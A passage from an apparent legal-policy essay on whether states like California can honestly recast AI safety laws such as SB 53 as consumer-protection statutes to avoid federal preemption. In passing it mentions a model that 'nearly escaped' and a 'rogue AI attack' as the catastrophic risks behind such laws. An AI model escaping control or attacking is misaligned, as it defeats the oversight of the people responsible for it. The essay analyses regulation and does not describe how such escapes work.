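Even if reframing worked in court, one could object that it is dishonest. Legislators who fear a biological attack should say so, and voters can't judge whether a law is working if its sponsors describe it as something else. The description also affects how officials enforce the law. An office enforcing a consumer statute will probably measure success by complaints resolved, and may pay little attention to a model that nearly escaped but harmed no customer.

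The usual reply is that laws often have several real aims, and lawyers ordinarily emphasize the one that most helps their case. SB 53's findings mentioned consumers, competition and public trust in 2025, when there was no federal field to avoid, so California wouldn't be inventing these aims for a lawsuit.

That reply is convincing for some duties and not for others. One test is whether a legislature would plausibly have passed the duty for the other aim alone. States have protected whistleblowers in many industries, and sellers normally tell customers a product's intended uses. But no legislature would require the internal-use summary just to inform consumers, since the law keeps it secret from them. Cal OES, which receives the summaries, introduces the duty on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page by saying that "collective safety" depends partly on developers taking due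 care.

The objection is therefore strongest when a state keeps a law's text and gives a new reason for it, at least if the state denies the old reason. It is much weaker when the state substantially rewrites the law, because a law that requires only the facts customers need is a consumer law, whatever first interested its sponsors in the subject. But the rewrite, though more honest, keeps less safety information than the unchanged text and so gives up more of the original law's purpose.

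Sponsors could reduce the problem by saying openly that they would have preferred to regulate catastrophic risk, that Congress has reserved that job for the federal government, and that the new bill does something narrower but still worth doing. New York's Hudson River sponsors were similarly open about the limits of state power. A court could treat the admission as evidence that the law targets AI developers, but California would have trouble hiding the connection anyway, because Wiener has complained publicly that SB 53 missed a rogue AI attack.
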